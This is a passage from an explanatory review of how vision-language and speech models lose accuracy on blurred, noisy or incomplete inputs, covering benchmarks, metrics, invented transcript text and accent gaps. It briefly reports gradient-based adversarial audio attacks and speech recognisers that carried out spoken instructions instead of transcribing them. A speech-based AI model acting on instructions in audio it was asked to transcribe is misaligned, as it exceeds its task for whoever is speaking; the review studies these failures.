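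Chance could also account for many of the reversals, in which a stronger corruption did less harm. Reversals occurred in 56.1% of the combinations of model and corruption on MMMU-Pro and 30.2% on MMBench. If three severities are equally harmful, their measured drops are equally likely to fall in any of six orders, ignoring ties. Only one of those orders rises steadily, so chance would produce a reversal five times out of six. On MMMU-Pro, half of the strongest corruptions lowered a model's score by one point or less. If severity made no difference in those cases, chance would produce reversals in about 41% of all combinations. On MMBench, a quarter of the strongest corruptions had such small effects, which gives about 21%. By this rough estimate, chance could explain around 70% of the reversals on each set of questions.

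Glass blur is still an exception. The average drop was smaller at the strongest setting than at the mildest, shrinking from 9.8 to 7.1 points for InternVL and from 7.0 to 4.1 for Qwen. Molmo's drop also shrank, from 6.9 to 6.1, but that change is small enough to be chance. The pattern may arise because the amount of blur is the only parameter listed as changing with severity. If the pixels move equally far at every severity, a stronger blur would smooth over more of the jagged edges that the scrambling creates.

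Testers could settle many of the doubtful cases with more questions. Using all 4,329 MMBench questions would reduce the margin of error for a typical mild corruption from 1.1 points to about 0.5.

### When damage seems to help

Corruption sometimes appears to raise accuracy. Qwen3-VL-4B scored higher on MMMU-Pro in 74.4% of the corrupted settings than on clean images. However, all 133 comparisons use the same clean score, and the average gain was about half a percentage point, or fewer than two questions out of 324. If chance made that clean score slightly low, most corruptions would appear to help.

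The share of visual gain lost can also be misleading for the same model. Saxena and colleagues call two corruptions truly adversarial because they removed more than 100% of its visual gain on MMMU-Pro. But that gain was 7.1 points, or 23 of the 324 questions, and each corruption reduced the number of correct answers by 24.

Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, argue that some accuracy gains on degraded images are real. They added noise, motion blur, defocus blur, snow or fog to images from several sets of questions and tested three models. On MathVista, which requires mathematical reasoning about pictures, each of the five corruptions raised LLaVA-v1.5-7B's accuracy, by 1.1 points on average. The table gives results for three sets of questions, with the lowest and highest scores among the five corruptions.

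| Model | MathVista, clean → corrupted | ScienceQA with images, clean → corrupted | TextVQA, clean → corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 23.3 → 24.1–24.8 | 64.9 → 63.5–65.6 | 58.2 → 53.2–57.1 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 26.5 → 25.2–30.7 | 71.3 → 71.3–72.2 | 63.8 → 51.5–62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61.6 → 52.9–61.6 | 79.3 → 75.4–77.5 | 77.9 → 54.2–73.7 |

The gains occurred on reasoning questions and in the two weaker models. On TextVQA, which tests reading text in pictures, every corruption lowered every model's score. No corruption improved Qwen2.5-VL-3B, by far the strongest of the three models on MathVista, on any of these three sets of questions.

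Xing and colleagues attribute the gains to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input contributes to an answer. They measured how strongly LLaVA-v1.5-7B's answers drew on each region of an image, then divided by the same measure for a general request to describe the image, to discount regions that attract attention whatever the question. On ScienceQA, attention generally became more concentrated as the corruption grew stronger. They suggest that corruption can suppress irrelevant detail and leave attention focused on the regions that matter.

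But attention may be more concentrated on a blurred image simply because fewer regions stand out, without being better directed. The explanation would be more convincing if attention moved towards the regions that people mark as relevant, and mainly on the questions where the model's answer changed from wrong to right. Xing and colleagues illustrate the shift with individual images but don't report either test in their main analysis.

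The gains are also small enough that some may be due to chance. A model that gets fewer than a quarter of the questions right is probably guessing at many of them, and random changes to guesses can raise a score as easily as lower it. LLaVA-v1.6's 4.2-point gain in fog is harder to attribute to chance, but it is the largest gain among many comparisons. Saxena and colleagues found average gains of only 0.1 to 0.2 points on MMBench, for example from slight darkening, and drew no strong conclusion from them.

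### Less reliable probabilities behind the same answers

Degrading an image can make a model less certain of correct answers even when it produces a real gain in accuracy. A model that answers multiple-choice questions assigns a probability to each option and picks the highest. If blur reduces the probability of the correct option from 90% to 60%, the model still picks it and accuracy doesn't change, but a smaller further change would now be enough to cause an error. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*, built a test called Bench-C to measure such changes in probability.

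Bench-C contains 849 multiple-choice questions from six existing benchmarks. To select them, the researchers ran three small models on about 4,000 candidates, with 19 corruptions at five severities. They favoured questions on which the models' answers varied most, and also considered variety of content. The selected questions often involve maps, charts and web pages, where fine detail matters.

Their Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) combines two quantities. The first is uncertainty, S, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the K options:

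$$S = -\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k}{\log K}$$

Here p with subscript k is the probability of option k. S is 0 if the model puts everything on one option and 1 if it rates all the options equally. The second quantity, C, is the gap between the model's confidence and the outcome:

$$C = \big|\mathbf{1}\{\text{answer is right}\} - \max_k p_k\big|$$

The bold 1 equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer given with 90% confidence therefore has a gap of 0.1, and a wrong one given with the same confidence has a gap of 0.9. If ΔS and ΔC are the changes from the clean image to the corrupted one, the score is

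$$\mathrm{RAS} = -\Delta C - [\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+ - [\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+$$

The notation [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The first penalty applies when the gap widens while the model becomes more certain. The second applies when the gap narrows but the model becomes less certain. A score of zero means no net change, and a negative score means the probabilities became less reliable.

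When confidence in the right answer fell from 90% to 60%, the gap grew from 0.1 to 0.4, so RAS is −0.3. Suppose instead that a model picks a wrong option with 40% confidence on the clean image and 80% on the blurred one, with the rest spread evenly over three other options. The gap grows by 0.4 and uncertainty falls by 0.44, so RAS is −0.4 − 0.4 × 0.44, or about −0.58. Accuracy does not change in either case.

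Accuracy can rise even while RAS falls. On a set of 100 questions, for example, mild blur might correct one wrong answer but reduce the model's confidence in 60 right ones from 90% to 85%. Accuracy then rises by one point, but the average RAS is −0.03 if nothing else changes and the model is as confident in the corrected answer as it was in the wrong one. Sui and colleagues respond to the claim that mild damage can help by arguing that the extra right answers may come with lower confidence in the other right answers.

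Answers that stay right or stay wrong under corruption also contribute to the fall in RAS, but the measurements suggest that their effect is small. Across 13 models, corruption turned 12.0% of answers from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right. Another 39.9% stayed right, with an average RAS of −0.019, and 43.2% stayed wrong, with an average of −0.021. Weighted by frequency, these last two groups account for only about a fifth of the overall fall in RAS. The rest comes from changes that accuracy already records. Ranking the models by RAS instead of accuracy drop moves none of them by more than two places.

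RAS can also penalise a model for being less confident about blurred images, as it should be. Suppose a model is 90% confident on clean images and 70% confident on blurred ones, and is right exactly that often. The average gap between its confidence and the score for each answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong) still rises from 0.18 to 0.42. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that they compare matched pairs of images and don't measure whether confidence agrees with accuracy over many questions. An operator who wants to know when to trust a model needs that measurement too.

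### The same model on different tests

The loss depends heavily on how testers choose their questions and corruptions. Three of the studies tested the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which makes the effect easy to see.

| Test | Accuracy on clean images | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Bench-C | 66.7% | 11.5 points |
| MLLM-IC, small version | 78.7% | 6.8 |
| Erol's blur test, compressed model | 100% by selection | 3 |

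Bench-C reports the largest drop partly because the researchers looked for questions that corruption affects. They say the results don't estimate how often models fail in general. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the largest drop of the 13 models but the highest accuracy on the corrupted images, at 55.2%. Falcon2 had the smallest drop and scored 40.0%.

Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*, designed the MLLM-IC benchmark to show which abilities each corruption harms. It covers 40 types of corruption and 34 abilities. For many corruptions, they set the highest severity at the point beyond which people would no longer recognise the image. They tested 11 models on the small version, which has 50 questions per ability. Average accuracy fell from 65.0% on clean images to 60.1% on corrupted ones.

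Blur was the most harmful group of corruptions in MLLM-IC, with an average loss of 9.9 points. Geometric changes to the whole image lowered scores by only 1.1 points. This small loss seems at odds with the idea that models are sensitive to spatial distortion because the two benchmarks group corruptions differently. MLLM-IC counts local warping as a change of shape, and such changes lowered scores by 5.7 points. Results from both benchmarks therefore suggest that models cope better with turning or tilting a whole picture than with distorting parts of it.

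The harm from blur also depends on the task. As blur increased from its mildest to its strongest level, the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-VL, fell by about 25% on recognising objects and their parts and by 17% on judging where things are. Blur would therefore harm a service that identifies spare parts from photographs more than one that describes the layout of a room.

### Compressed models for small devices

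A phone or a small robot has too little memory for a large model, so developers use a smaller one or compress a large one by storing each parameter with fewer bits. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) compared the two approaches using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compressed from 16 bits per parameter to four, and SmolVLM2-500M, which has about a fifteenth as many parameters and was not compressed. The compressed model needed about 4.5 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needed about 1 gigabyte.

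Erol blurred 100 images that both models had originally got right. Each model then got three wrong, so the smaller one appeared just as robust. But with so few images, the true loss for either model could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%. The selection also favours the smaller model, because it excludes every image that only the larger one got right. On clean images from VQAv2, a set of open questions about photographs, the larger model was right 55.6% of the time and the smaller one 47.8%.

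Erol also found that compression made Qwen2.5-VL-7B three points more sensitive to blur. That is a difference of three answers, which is too small to justify avoiding compression without a larger test.

### Comparisons with people

A model's loss on damaged images is easier to interpret alongside what people can still see in them. In R-Bench, published in October 2024, Li and colleagues tested 20 models on multiple-choice questions, open questions and captions. Most of the damage was synthetic, but some came from real changes in front of or inside a camera. Absolute robustness is a model's score on the damaged image. Relative robustness is its score on the clean image multiplied by the agreement between its outputs for the clean and damaged images. Unlike in MMCBench, a model can't earn credit on this measure by repeating a mistake.

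GPT-4o came first among the models on both scores, but it did worse than people on damaged images. Its score fell from 0.644 with the mildest damage to 0.604 with the strongest, while the human score, an average of the middle three of five people's scores, stayed at about 0.67. The researchers had meant the strongest damage to mislead people, so either they made it too mild or people coped better than expected.

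GPT-4o scored 0.656 on images damaged by compression, close to the 0.663 scored by people. The gap was larger for decoding faults that shift colour or brightness (0.620 against 0.708). Because this comparison covers only damaged images, part of each gap may come from questions that GPT-4o would also have got wrong on undamaged images.

### Closed models

Closed models can also lose a lot of accuracy. In the small version of MLLM-IC, blur reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by 16.9 points, the largest loss of any model tested, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 14.4. Both scored high on clean images, so their accuracy could fall further than that of the weakest models, but LLaVA-1.5 started only four points below GPT-4o and lost 8.5.

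These two models are now old. Saxena and colleagues later expanded VLM-RobustBench to 15 models from five families for ICML 2026, including a newer closed model, GPT-5.4-mini. Their main findings did not change. Mild glass blur still lowered MMBench scores by about 8 points on average, and the largest drops still reached 34 points. None of the studies discussed here tests the leading closed models of late 2026, so those models could lose much less or about as much.

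Measuring a model's accuracy drop requires only its answers, but RAS also requires the probability it assigns to each option, which many providers don't reveal. Sui and colleagues estimate these probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the model picks each option. They tested this on Qwen3-VL-Plus, whose true probabilities are available. On 100 questions under one type of corruption, the estimated probabilities gave a RAS of −0.036 and the true ones gave −0.037.

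## How much speech models lose on degraded audio

The best speech recognisers now make few extra errors in moderate noise or echo, but many more when several kinds of damage combine or part of the recording is missing. Some also write fluent sentences that nobody said, most often when a recording contains little or no speech.

### How Speech Robust Bench measures damage

Speech Robust Bench, which Shah and colleagues published in 2024, is roughly the speech equivalent of ImageNet-C. Most of its 114 conditions start from clean audiobooks and TED talks, to which a program adds background noise, echo, hiss or effects such as a change of pitch. Others use real recordings of meetings, dinner parties and accented speakers, and the rest are adversarial attacks. The background noise is fairly mild, with a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 10, 20, 30 or 40 dB. Saini and colleagues would count all of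 these except 10 dB as high.

Unlike MMCBench, Speech Robust Bench compares each transcript with what the speaker actually said. Its basic measure is WER degradation, the rise in word error rate:

$$\mathrm{WERD}_s = \mathrm{WER}(X_s) - \mathrm{WER}(X)$$

WER degradation is a recogniser's word error rate (WER) on X_s, a set of speech recorded or altered under condition s, minus its WER on X, a set of clean recordings. If a recogniser makes 8 errors per 100 words on clean speech and 20 with traffic noise, its WER degradation is 12 percentage points.

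Shah and colleagues then adjust for how badly each condition harms the sound. They estimate the loss of quality with DNSMOS and PESQ, two programs that predict how people would rate a recording. They rescale this loss to an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 25, then divide the WER degradation by it, so errors count for more in easier conditions. Their published figures suggest that they treat the rescaled loss as a percentage. A 12-point rise in WER would then become 12/0.5, or 24, in a condition of average difficulty, and 12/0.75, or 16, in a harder one.

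Dividing by difficulty can distort an average. A condition two standard deviations milder than the average would have a difficulty of zero, which would leave its adjusted score undefined. Accented speech recorded in a quiet room sounds good, so it is rated as low difficulty and its errors get a large weight. Canary, a recogniser from Nvidia, had a WER degradation of 205 points on accented Spanish, which the adjustment turned into 700. That one category raised Canary's average score in Spanish from about 24 to 120.

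### The 2024 results

| Recogniser | WER on clean English | Ordinary conditions (adjusted score) | Attack tailored to each recording | One attack for all recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0% | 13.0 | +53.6 points | +6.2 points |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 5.9% | 15.0 | +69.1 | +10.9 |
| Canary 1B | 6.0% | 17.5 | +61.7 | +14.8 |
| Whisper base | 9.6% | 33.6 | +88.5 | +2.7 |
| Wav2Vec2 large | 9.7% | 42.4 | +31.1 | +16.6 |

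Whisper large-v2 was the most robust to everyday corruptions. Canary came fifth, although it led the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking based on ordinary recordings, where Whisper large-v2 was tenth. Canary was about as robust as Whisper to background noise and hiss but much less robust to echo and to changes of speed or pitch. Canary would still rank fifth among the nine English recognisers in the main results if the average excluded special effects.

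Real conversations degraded speech recognition far more than simulated noise did. Whisper large-v2 had an adjusted score (higher is worse) of 3.1 for added background noise but 40.9 for meetings and dinner parties recorded from across the room. Distance can't explain most of that difference, because the score was still 34.9 with microphones close to the speakers. Speaking style may explain some of it, since people at a dinner party interrupt each other and leave sentences unfinished, unlike audiobook readers.

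The models ranked differently under adversarial attack. Shah and colleagues tailored some attacks to one model and one recording, using gradients to find a quiet added sound that made the transcript as wrong as possible. These attacks raised WER by 31.1 points for Wav2Vec2 large and 53.6 for Whisper large-v2, the reverse of their order under ordinary conditions. They also computed a single sound from practice recordings and added it to new ones, which raised WER by 16.6 points for Wav2Vec2 large and 6.2 for Whisper large-v2. Of the five models, Whisper base was the most vulnerable to tailored attacks but the least vulnerable to the shared sound.

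Larger models tended to be more robust to everyday corruptions, while the amount of training data made only a minor difference. Recognisers that were more accurate on clean speech also tended to be more robust, but this relationship was much weaker for adversarial attacks.

### Missing sound, echo, noise and silence

The newest recognisers pass their encoder's output to a large language model, but none of those in the table does. Ginjala and colleagues compared both kinds in 2026 on damaged recordings. They added noise, added echo, inserted silence at a random point, or replaced stretches with zeros.

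Noise and echo did little harm to the better models on Fair-Speech, a set of about 26,000 recordings of US speakers reading prompts. With noise as loud as the speech (0 dB), Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's word error rate (WER) rose from 4.7% to 7.4%, and Whisper large-v3's rose from 7.8% to 12.1%. In a simulated room where echoes took one second to die away, their WERs were 5.0% and 8.4%.

Missing sound did much more damage.

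| Recogniser | Passes sound to a large language model? | Clean WER | WER with 30% of the sound missing | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | yes | 4.7% | 33.9% | 29.2 points |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | yes | 6.6% | 35.8% | 29.2 |
| Whisper large-v3 | no | 7.8% | 36.8% | 29.0 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | yes | 8.0% | 38.4% | 30.4 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | yes | 9.0% | 43.4% | 34.4 |
| Whisper small | no | 11.5% | 57.8% | 46.3 |
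| Wav2Vec2 large | no | 32.1% | 58.9% | 26.8 |

Qwen3-ASR had the lowest WER on damaged recordings, so Ginjala and colleagues call it the most robust. But its WER rose as much as Whisper large-v3's, so it led because it was already more accurate on undamaged recordings. Several of the rises are close to 30 points, about what we would expect if recognisers get the words in the missing 30% of the audio wrong and most of the others right.

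The models differed more in how many words they added. With 30% of the sound missing, Whisper small added 51,797 words, or about two per recording, and 86% of them came from loops in which it repeated a phrase. Whisper large-v3 added 10,365. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B added 1,353, about one for every 20 recordings, and only 3% were repetitions.

A large language model doesn't prevent repetition loops by itself. The two Granite models added 7,689 and 10,187 words, and about half were repetitions. Ginjala and colleagues suspect the cause is the Q-former, a component that condenses the sound into a much shorter list of numbers before the language model receives it. The comparison supports this only weakly, because the models also had different training data.

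Inserting silence is a useful test because it leaves the speech intact, except for the occasional word it splits. It barely affected Qwen3-ASR and Canary-Qwen, but errors from Whisper and Granite rose almost in proportion to the length of the silence.

### Combined damage in a banking assistant

Real recordings often have several faults at once. In *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), Haq, Rudovic and colleagues tested speech recognisers for a bank's voice assistant on 2,919 recordings of customers' questions, such as how much they had spent at a shop. They recorded 90 people in quiet surroundings and added the faults afterwards.

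| Condition | WER | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6.0% | – |
| Echo | 9.8% | 3.8 points |
| Noise, music or chatter | 11.8% | 5.8 |
| Telephone line | 12.9% | 6.9 |
| Other people talking | 20.0% | 14.0 |
| Combined effects of device, audio coding and quiet speech | 28.6% | 22.6 |

Competing speech did more than twice as much harm as noise, even though some of the noise was louder than any of the competing speech. A recogniser can't reject a second voice as non-speech, and it may transcribe the wrong person. The combined condition was the worst, but Haq and colleagues did not test each part alone at the same strength, so it is unclear whether the parts did more harm together than they would have done separately.

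Qwen3-ASR-1.7B was the most accurate recogniser when it received each recording whole, with an average WER of 11.1% over the six conditions. Its average rose to 15.2% when it processed the sound in one-second pieces, as an assistant might to respond quickly. Tests on complete recordings can therefore overstate how well a recogniser will do in a live conversation.

### Audio-language models in noise

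An audio-language model may answer a question correctly even if it misses some of the words. *PolySpeech-100* (Yang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with multiple-choice questions about spoken passages in more than 100 languages and dialects. It tests four open models on recordings with added white noise. The stronger noise setting has a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of about 0 to 5 dB.

Guessing gives 25% accuracy, so the table also shows the share of above-chance accuracy that each model lost. For example, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 59.9 points above chance in the major languages and lost 9.0 of those points, or 15%.

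| Model | Ten major languages, clean → noisy | Share lost | 81 languages with little training data, clean → noisy | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 84.9% → 75.9% | 15% | 40.2% → 33.0% | 47% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 84.8% → 65.7% | 32% | 43.3% → 31.0% | 67% |
| MiMo-Audio | 61.1% → 49.3% | 33% | 33.7% → 28.1% | 64% |
| Step-Audio-2 | 60.4% → 47.4% | 37% | 31.6% → 28.7% | 43% |

All four models lost fewer points in the less-resourced languages, but a larger share of their clean-speech accuracy. Qwen2.5-Omni and Fun-Audio-Chat were equally accurate on clean speech in the major languages, but Fun-Audio-Chat lost twice as much accuracy when noise was added. At about 20 dB, no model lost more than 6 points in any group of languages. The stronger noise setting was a steady hiss, without the voices and sudden sounds of the noisy street to which Yang and colleagues compare it. The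 noise test left out Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model on clean recordings.

A model that recognised a bad recording could ask the user to repeat the request. *MRMAD* (2026), by Li, Yang and colleagues, suggests that open models are poor at recognising damaged audio. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking, one of the better open models, was given a clean recording and a damaged version, and chose the right type of damage from four options 36.6% of the time. It picked the more (or less) damaged of two recordings 60.7% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Most other open models were close to chance on both tasks, and people did much better in a small comparison.

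### Fluent words that nobody said

Whisper and recognisers built on large language models write a transcript one piece at a time. A piece is a word or part of a word, and the probability of a whole transcript is the product of the probabilities of its pieces:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},\, x)$$

Here x is the recording and w_t is the t-th piece of the transcript. Each piece depends on both the sound and the text written so far. Clear speech largely determines the next word, but when the recording contains only a hum, the model follows patterns learned from its training transcripts and produces fluent text because those transcripts were fluent.

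A recogniser ends a transcript when an end marker becomes the most probable next piece of output. To return nothing for a silent recording, it would have to produce that marker immediately. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, argues that recognisers rarely learn this in training because developers usually trim recordings to the parts that contain speech. Recognisers get stuck repeating a phrase for a related reason. Once the phrase has appeared twice, the text so far makes a third copy more probable.

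The invented phrases often show where the training text came from. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, found that "thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of the text that Whisper large-v3 wrote for recordings without speech. Subtitle credits also appeared, which suggests that the model learned from online videos.

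Transcription errors are easier to notice when the text is garbled than when it is fluent. Wav2Vec2 maps sound straight to characters, so a sound it can't identify tends to become a misspelt fragment. In an example from Ginjala and colleagues, Whisper large-v3 turned "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" into "perhaps we should just go and see what happens", which contains nothing to make a reader suspicious. Ordinary mishearing can also produce real words, as when "the sky" becomes "this guy", but those words resemble the sound.

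Recognisers built on large language models can also fail in other ways. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) describes models that translated speech instead of transcribing it, or carried out a spoken instruction instead of writing it down.

WER can't be calculated for a recording without speech, because it divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero. Researchers instead count how many of these recordings the model outputs any text for, as *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) explains.

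### How often recognisers invent text

The best-known estimate is from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), which tested Whisper on more than 13,000 recordings from AphasiaBank. AphasiaBank is a collection for research on aphasia, a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that can make people pause for a long time between words. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of those, 38% (about 0.4% of all transcripts) could do harm, for example by adding violence or a false claim of authority.

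In one example from Koenecke and colleagues, a speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella. Whisper transcribed the sentence correctly and then added several more, including one about a "terror knife" and killing a number of people.

Later estimates range from almost zero to almost 100%, mainly because researchers used very different recordings. Zolkepli tested Whisper on music and other sounds without speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) used a different set of recordings without speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech, not the Whisper model, includes a test of newer recognisers on noise alone.

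Other researchers used recordings of real speech. For *HALAS* (2026), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues had people mark words that seven speech recognisers had invented when transcribing company earnings calls. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) uses parliamentary speech and noisier telephone calls, and *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) uses standard test recordings in Mandarin and English.

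| Recordings | Recognisers | Share with invented text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Whisper large-v3 | 97.0% | Zolkepli |
| Other sounds without speech | Whisper large-v3 | 89.9% | Zolkepli |
| Another set without speech | Whisper large-v3 | 86.9% | Aparin and colleagues |
| 301,317 noises, silences and other sounds | Whisper large-v3 | 40.3% | Barański and colleagues, 2025 |
| Noise alone | four built on language models | 25.2–35.5% | *Whisper-Aware LLM* |
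| Difficult parts of earnings calls | seven, including Whisper | 21.4–43.8% | Barański and colleagues, 2026 |
| Noisy telephone calls | two audio-language models | up to 20% | *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs* |
| Standard test recordings | four built on language models | 0.01–0.4% | *Rethinking Entropy Allocation* |

The rates for recordings without speech matter for systems that record continuously, such as a meeting recorder left running during a break. They are not estimates of how often a dictation user will get invented text, since dictation recordings rarely lack speech. The earnings-call rates are higher than normal because Barański and colleagues chose the recordings on which the seven recognisers disagreed most.

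The very low rates on standard recordings may understate the problem. Zolkepli searched several collections for long repetitions and for words transcribed where a separate speech detector found no speech, both clear signs of failure. The search flagged 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, which is uncut YouTube sound, but only 0.41% from GigaSpeech, which keeps only the speech from podcasts and YouTube. A test built from recordings like GigaSpeech's will therefore miss most of these failures.

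Settings explain some of the remaining differences. In 2025, Barański and colleagues set Whisper's language to English and kept most of its default settings, which include checks for silence. Zolkepli switched off one of Whisper's safeguards and did not specify the language. Results also depend on whether any output counts or only words. Whisper large-v3 produced some output, even if only a full stop, for all 42 recordings of room noise, but it wrote words for 61.9% of them.

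The length of a recording has a large effect on how often Whisper invents text. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended the same 200 sounds, Whisper invented text for 52.1% of the one-second versions, 11.6% of the ten-second versions and 62.3% of the thirty-second versions. The same sound often produced different text at different lengths, so the words depended on more than what the sound resembled.

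They also added sounds to 80 short recordings of speech that Whisper had transcribed correctly. Whisper detectably invented text or got stuck in loops in 0.3% of cases when one second of sound was added before or after the speech, and in 44.5% when thirty seconds was added. The rate rose only slightly, to 46.1%, when the noise also overlapped the speech. In a similar test with new sounds, Whisper's WER was 104.8%, even with its safeguards on and with speech it could transcribe correctly without the added sound. For this model, a long stretch of non-speech sound before or after the speech was far more harmful than moderate noise over it.

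Newer recognisers invent text less often, but they still do it. Qwen3-ASR rarely added words when Ginjala and colleagues deleted parts of a sentence, but a Qwen3-ASR model still wrote text for 25.2% of the noise-only recordings in *Whisper-Aware LLM*. Some real speech in the recording may be enough to keep the model from inventing text.

Most inventions are short. In *HALAS*, each recogniser's ten most common phrases, typically "you", "okay" or "thank you", made up 55% of its inventions on average. Such phrases may be harmless in meeting notes, but if an assistant has just asked whether to make a payment, an invented "yes" could approve it. A language model rated more than a quarter of each recogniser's inventions as severe, meaning that they contradicted or changed what the speaker had meant.

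### Where accent and noise combine

Accent can cause errors without any noise, as the gaps that Metzger and colleagues measured show. To find out whether noise makes an accent gap worse, testers need to compare two groups of speakers with and without the same noise:

$$I = \big(\mathrm{WER}_{A,\text{noisy}} - \mathrm{WER}_{A,\text{clean}}\big) - \big(\mathrm{WER}_{B,\text{noisy}} - \mathrm{WER}_{B,\text{clean}}\big)$$

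A and B are the two groups. If I is zero, noise adds the same number of errors for both, so the gap between them does not change. If I is positive, noise adds more errors for group A than for group B.

Ginjala and colleagues report that noise at 10 dB raised Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's WER from 7.8% to 11.3% for speakers with Indian accents and from 5.8% to 7.4% for speakers with US accents. I is therefore 3.5 − 1.6, or 1.9 points, and the gap between the groups nearly doubled, from 2.0 to 3.9 points. The 95% margins on the clean figures are about 1.2 and 0.7 points, so the result is suggestive but not certain.

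The paper's own measure of disparity, the highest word error rate (WER) of any accent group divided by the lowest, rose from 1.82 to 2.96, which looks more dramatic. Part of the increase comes from the Canadian group, whose WER fell from 4.6% to 3.9% in noise. That group had only 99 recordings, and noise is unlikely to have made them easier to understand.

The ratio between two groups' WERs can also make a recogniser look fairer when degraded audio has raised its errors for both. If the groups have WERs of 5% and 15%, the ratio is 3. If missing sound adds 30 points to both, the ratio falls to about 1.3, although the gap is still 10 points and both groups get many more errors. When Ginjala and colleagues removed 30% of the sound, the ratio between ethnic groups fell for all nine recognisers.

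Inserting silence into recordings raised Whisper large-v3's WER for one accent group and lowered it for another. When the silence was three quarters as long as the original recording, WER rose from 7.7% to 30.4% for speakers with English accents from England, almost entirely because the model added words. For speakers with Indian accents, it fell from 19.2% to 14.5%. Neither change is good evidence about the accents themselves. On the clean recordings, the 95% interval for the Indian group ran from 9.5% to 43.5%, which suggests that a few recordings with long loops of repeated text produced much of the average. A few more loops in the English group could have produced its rise.

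In the banking test, damage to the sound affected WER much more than accent did for most recognisers. Averaged over all conditions, WER differed by 1.5 to 3.3 points between the best and worst of four accent groups, compared with 22.6 points between the clean and combined conditions. The exception was Qwen3-ASR when it processed audio in one-second pieces, which would make an assistant faster. Compared with processing whole recordings, this raised WER from 11.4% to 22.2% for Scottish speakers and by less than 3 points for the other groups.

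*PAREDA* (2026), by Jin, Srirag and Joshi, shows how easily comparisons of noise robustness between accents can mislead. White noise raised one recogniser's word error rate by 23.3 points for a Chinese speaker of English but by only 5.8 for an Australian. With two other recognisers, the increases for these speakers differed by less than 2 points. Each accent also had only one speaker, so the result could reflect that person's voice or microphone.

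Long pauses show more clearly how a speaker's traits and the audio can combine to cause errors. Koenecke and colleagues found more invented text in transcripts of speakers who paused longer, as many people with aphasia do, and the tests with added silence show that silence alone can trigger it. An operator could measure this risk by reporting invented text separately for speakers with short and long pauses, including people with aphasia, since an average WER would not show it.

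## Does robustness to one bring robustness to the other?

If common corruptions and adversarial perturbations expose the same weakness, a team can test for one and learn about the other, and a single remedy might work for both. The case for a shared cause is good for random noise and weaker for blur. Training a model to resist attacks has usually made it worse at handling fog and low contrast.

The main argument for a shared cause comes from Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They studied image classifiers and Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount drawn from a bell curve to each pixel value. They argue that if a model misclassifies some noisy copies of an image, we should expect it to misclassify some image very close to the original too, so adversarial perturbations would need no special explanation.

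### Deriving the distance to the nearest error

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, so we can treat it as a point in 3,072-dimensional space. A linear model divides that space with a flat boundary, and every point on the far side is an error. Let d be the shortest distance from the image to the boundary, and let σ be the noise level, which is the standard deviation of the bell curve that the noise follows.

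Noise moves the image in every direction at once, but only movement straight towards the boundary can cause an error. That part of the movement is σZ, where Z is a normal random variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model fails when σZ exceeds d, so its error rate μ on noisy copies is

$$\mu = \mathbb{P}(\sigma Z > d) = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here Φ(t) is the probability that Z is less than t. Solving for d gives

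$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

The inverse function Φ⁻¹ is negative for error rates below 50%, so d is positive. In Ford and colleagues' example, the model gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at a noise level σ of 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the distance d to the nearest error is 0.23. A typical noisy copy is at a distance of σ√n, where n is the number of dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions, that is 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error.

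The gap arises because noise spreads its movement over thousands of directions. The small changes combine into a large total distance, but the movement in any one direction is only about 0.1. An attacker can put the whole change into the direction of the nearest error. In three dimensions, an attacker would have no such advantage, because a typical noisy copy would be only 0.17 from the original, closer than the nearest error. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the same error rate would put the nearest error about 167 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy.

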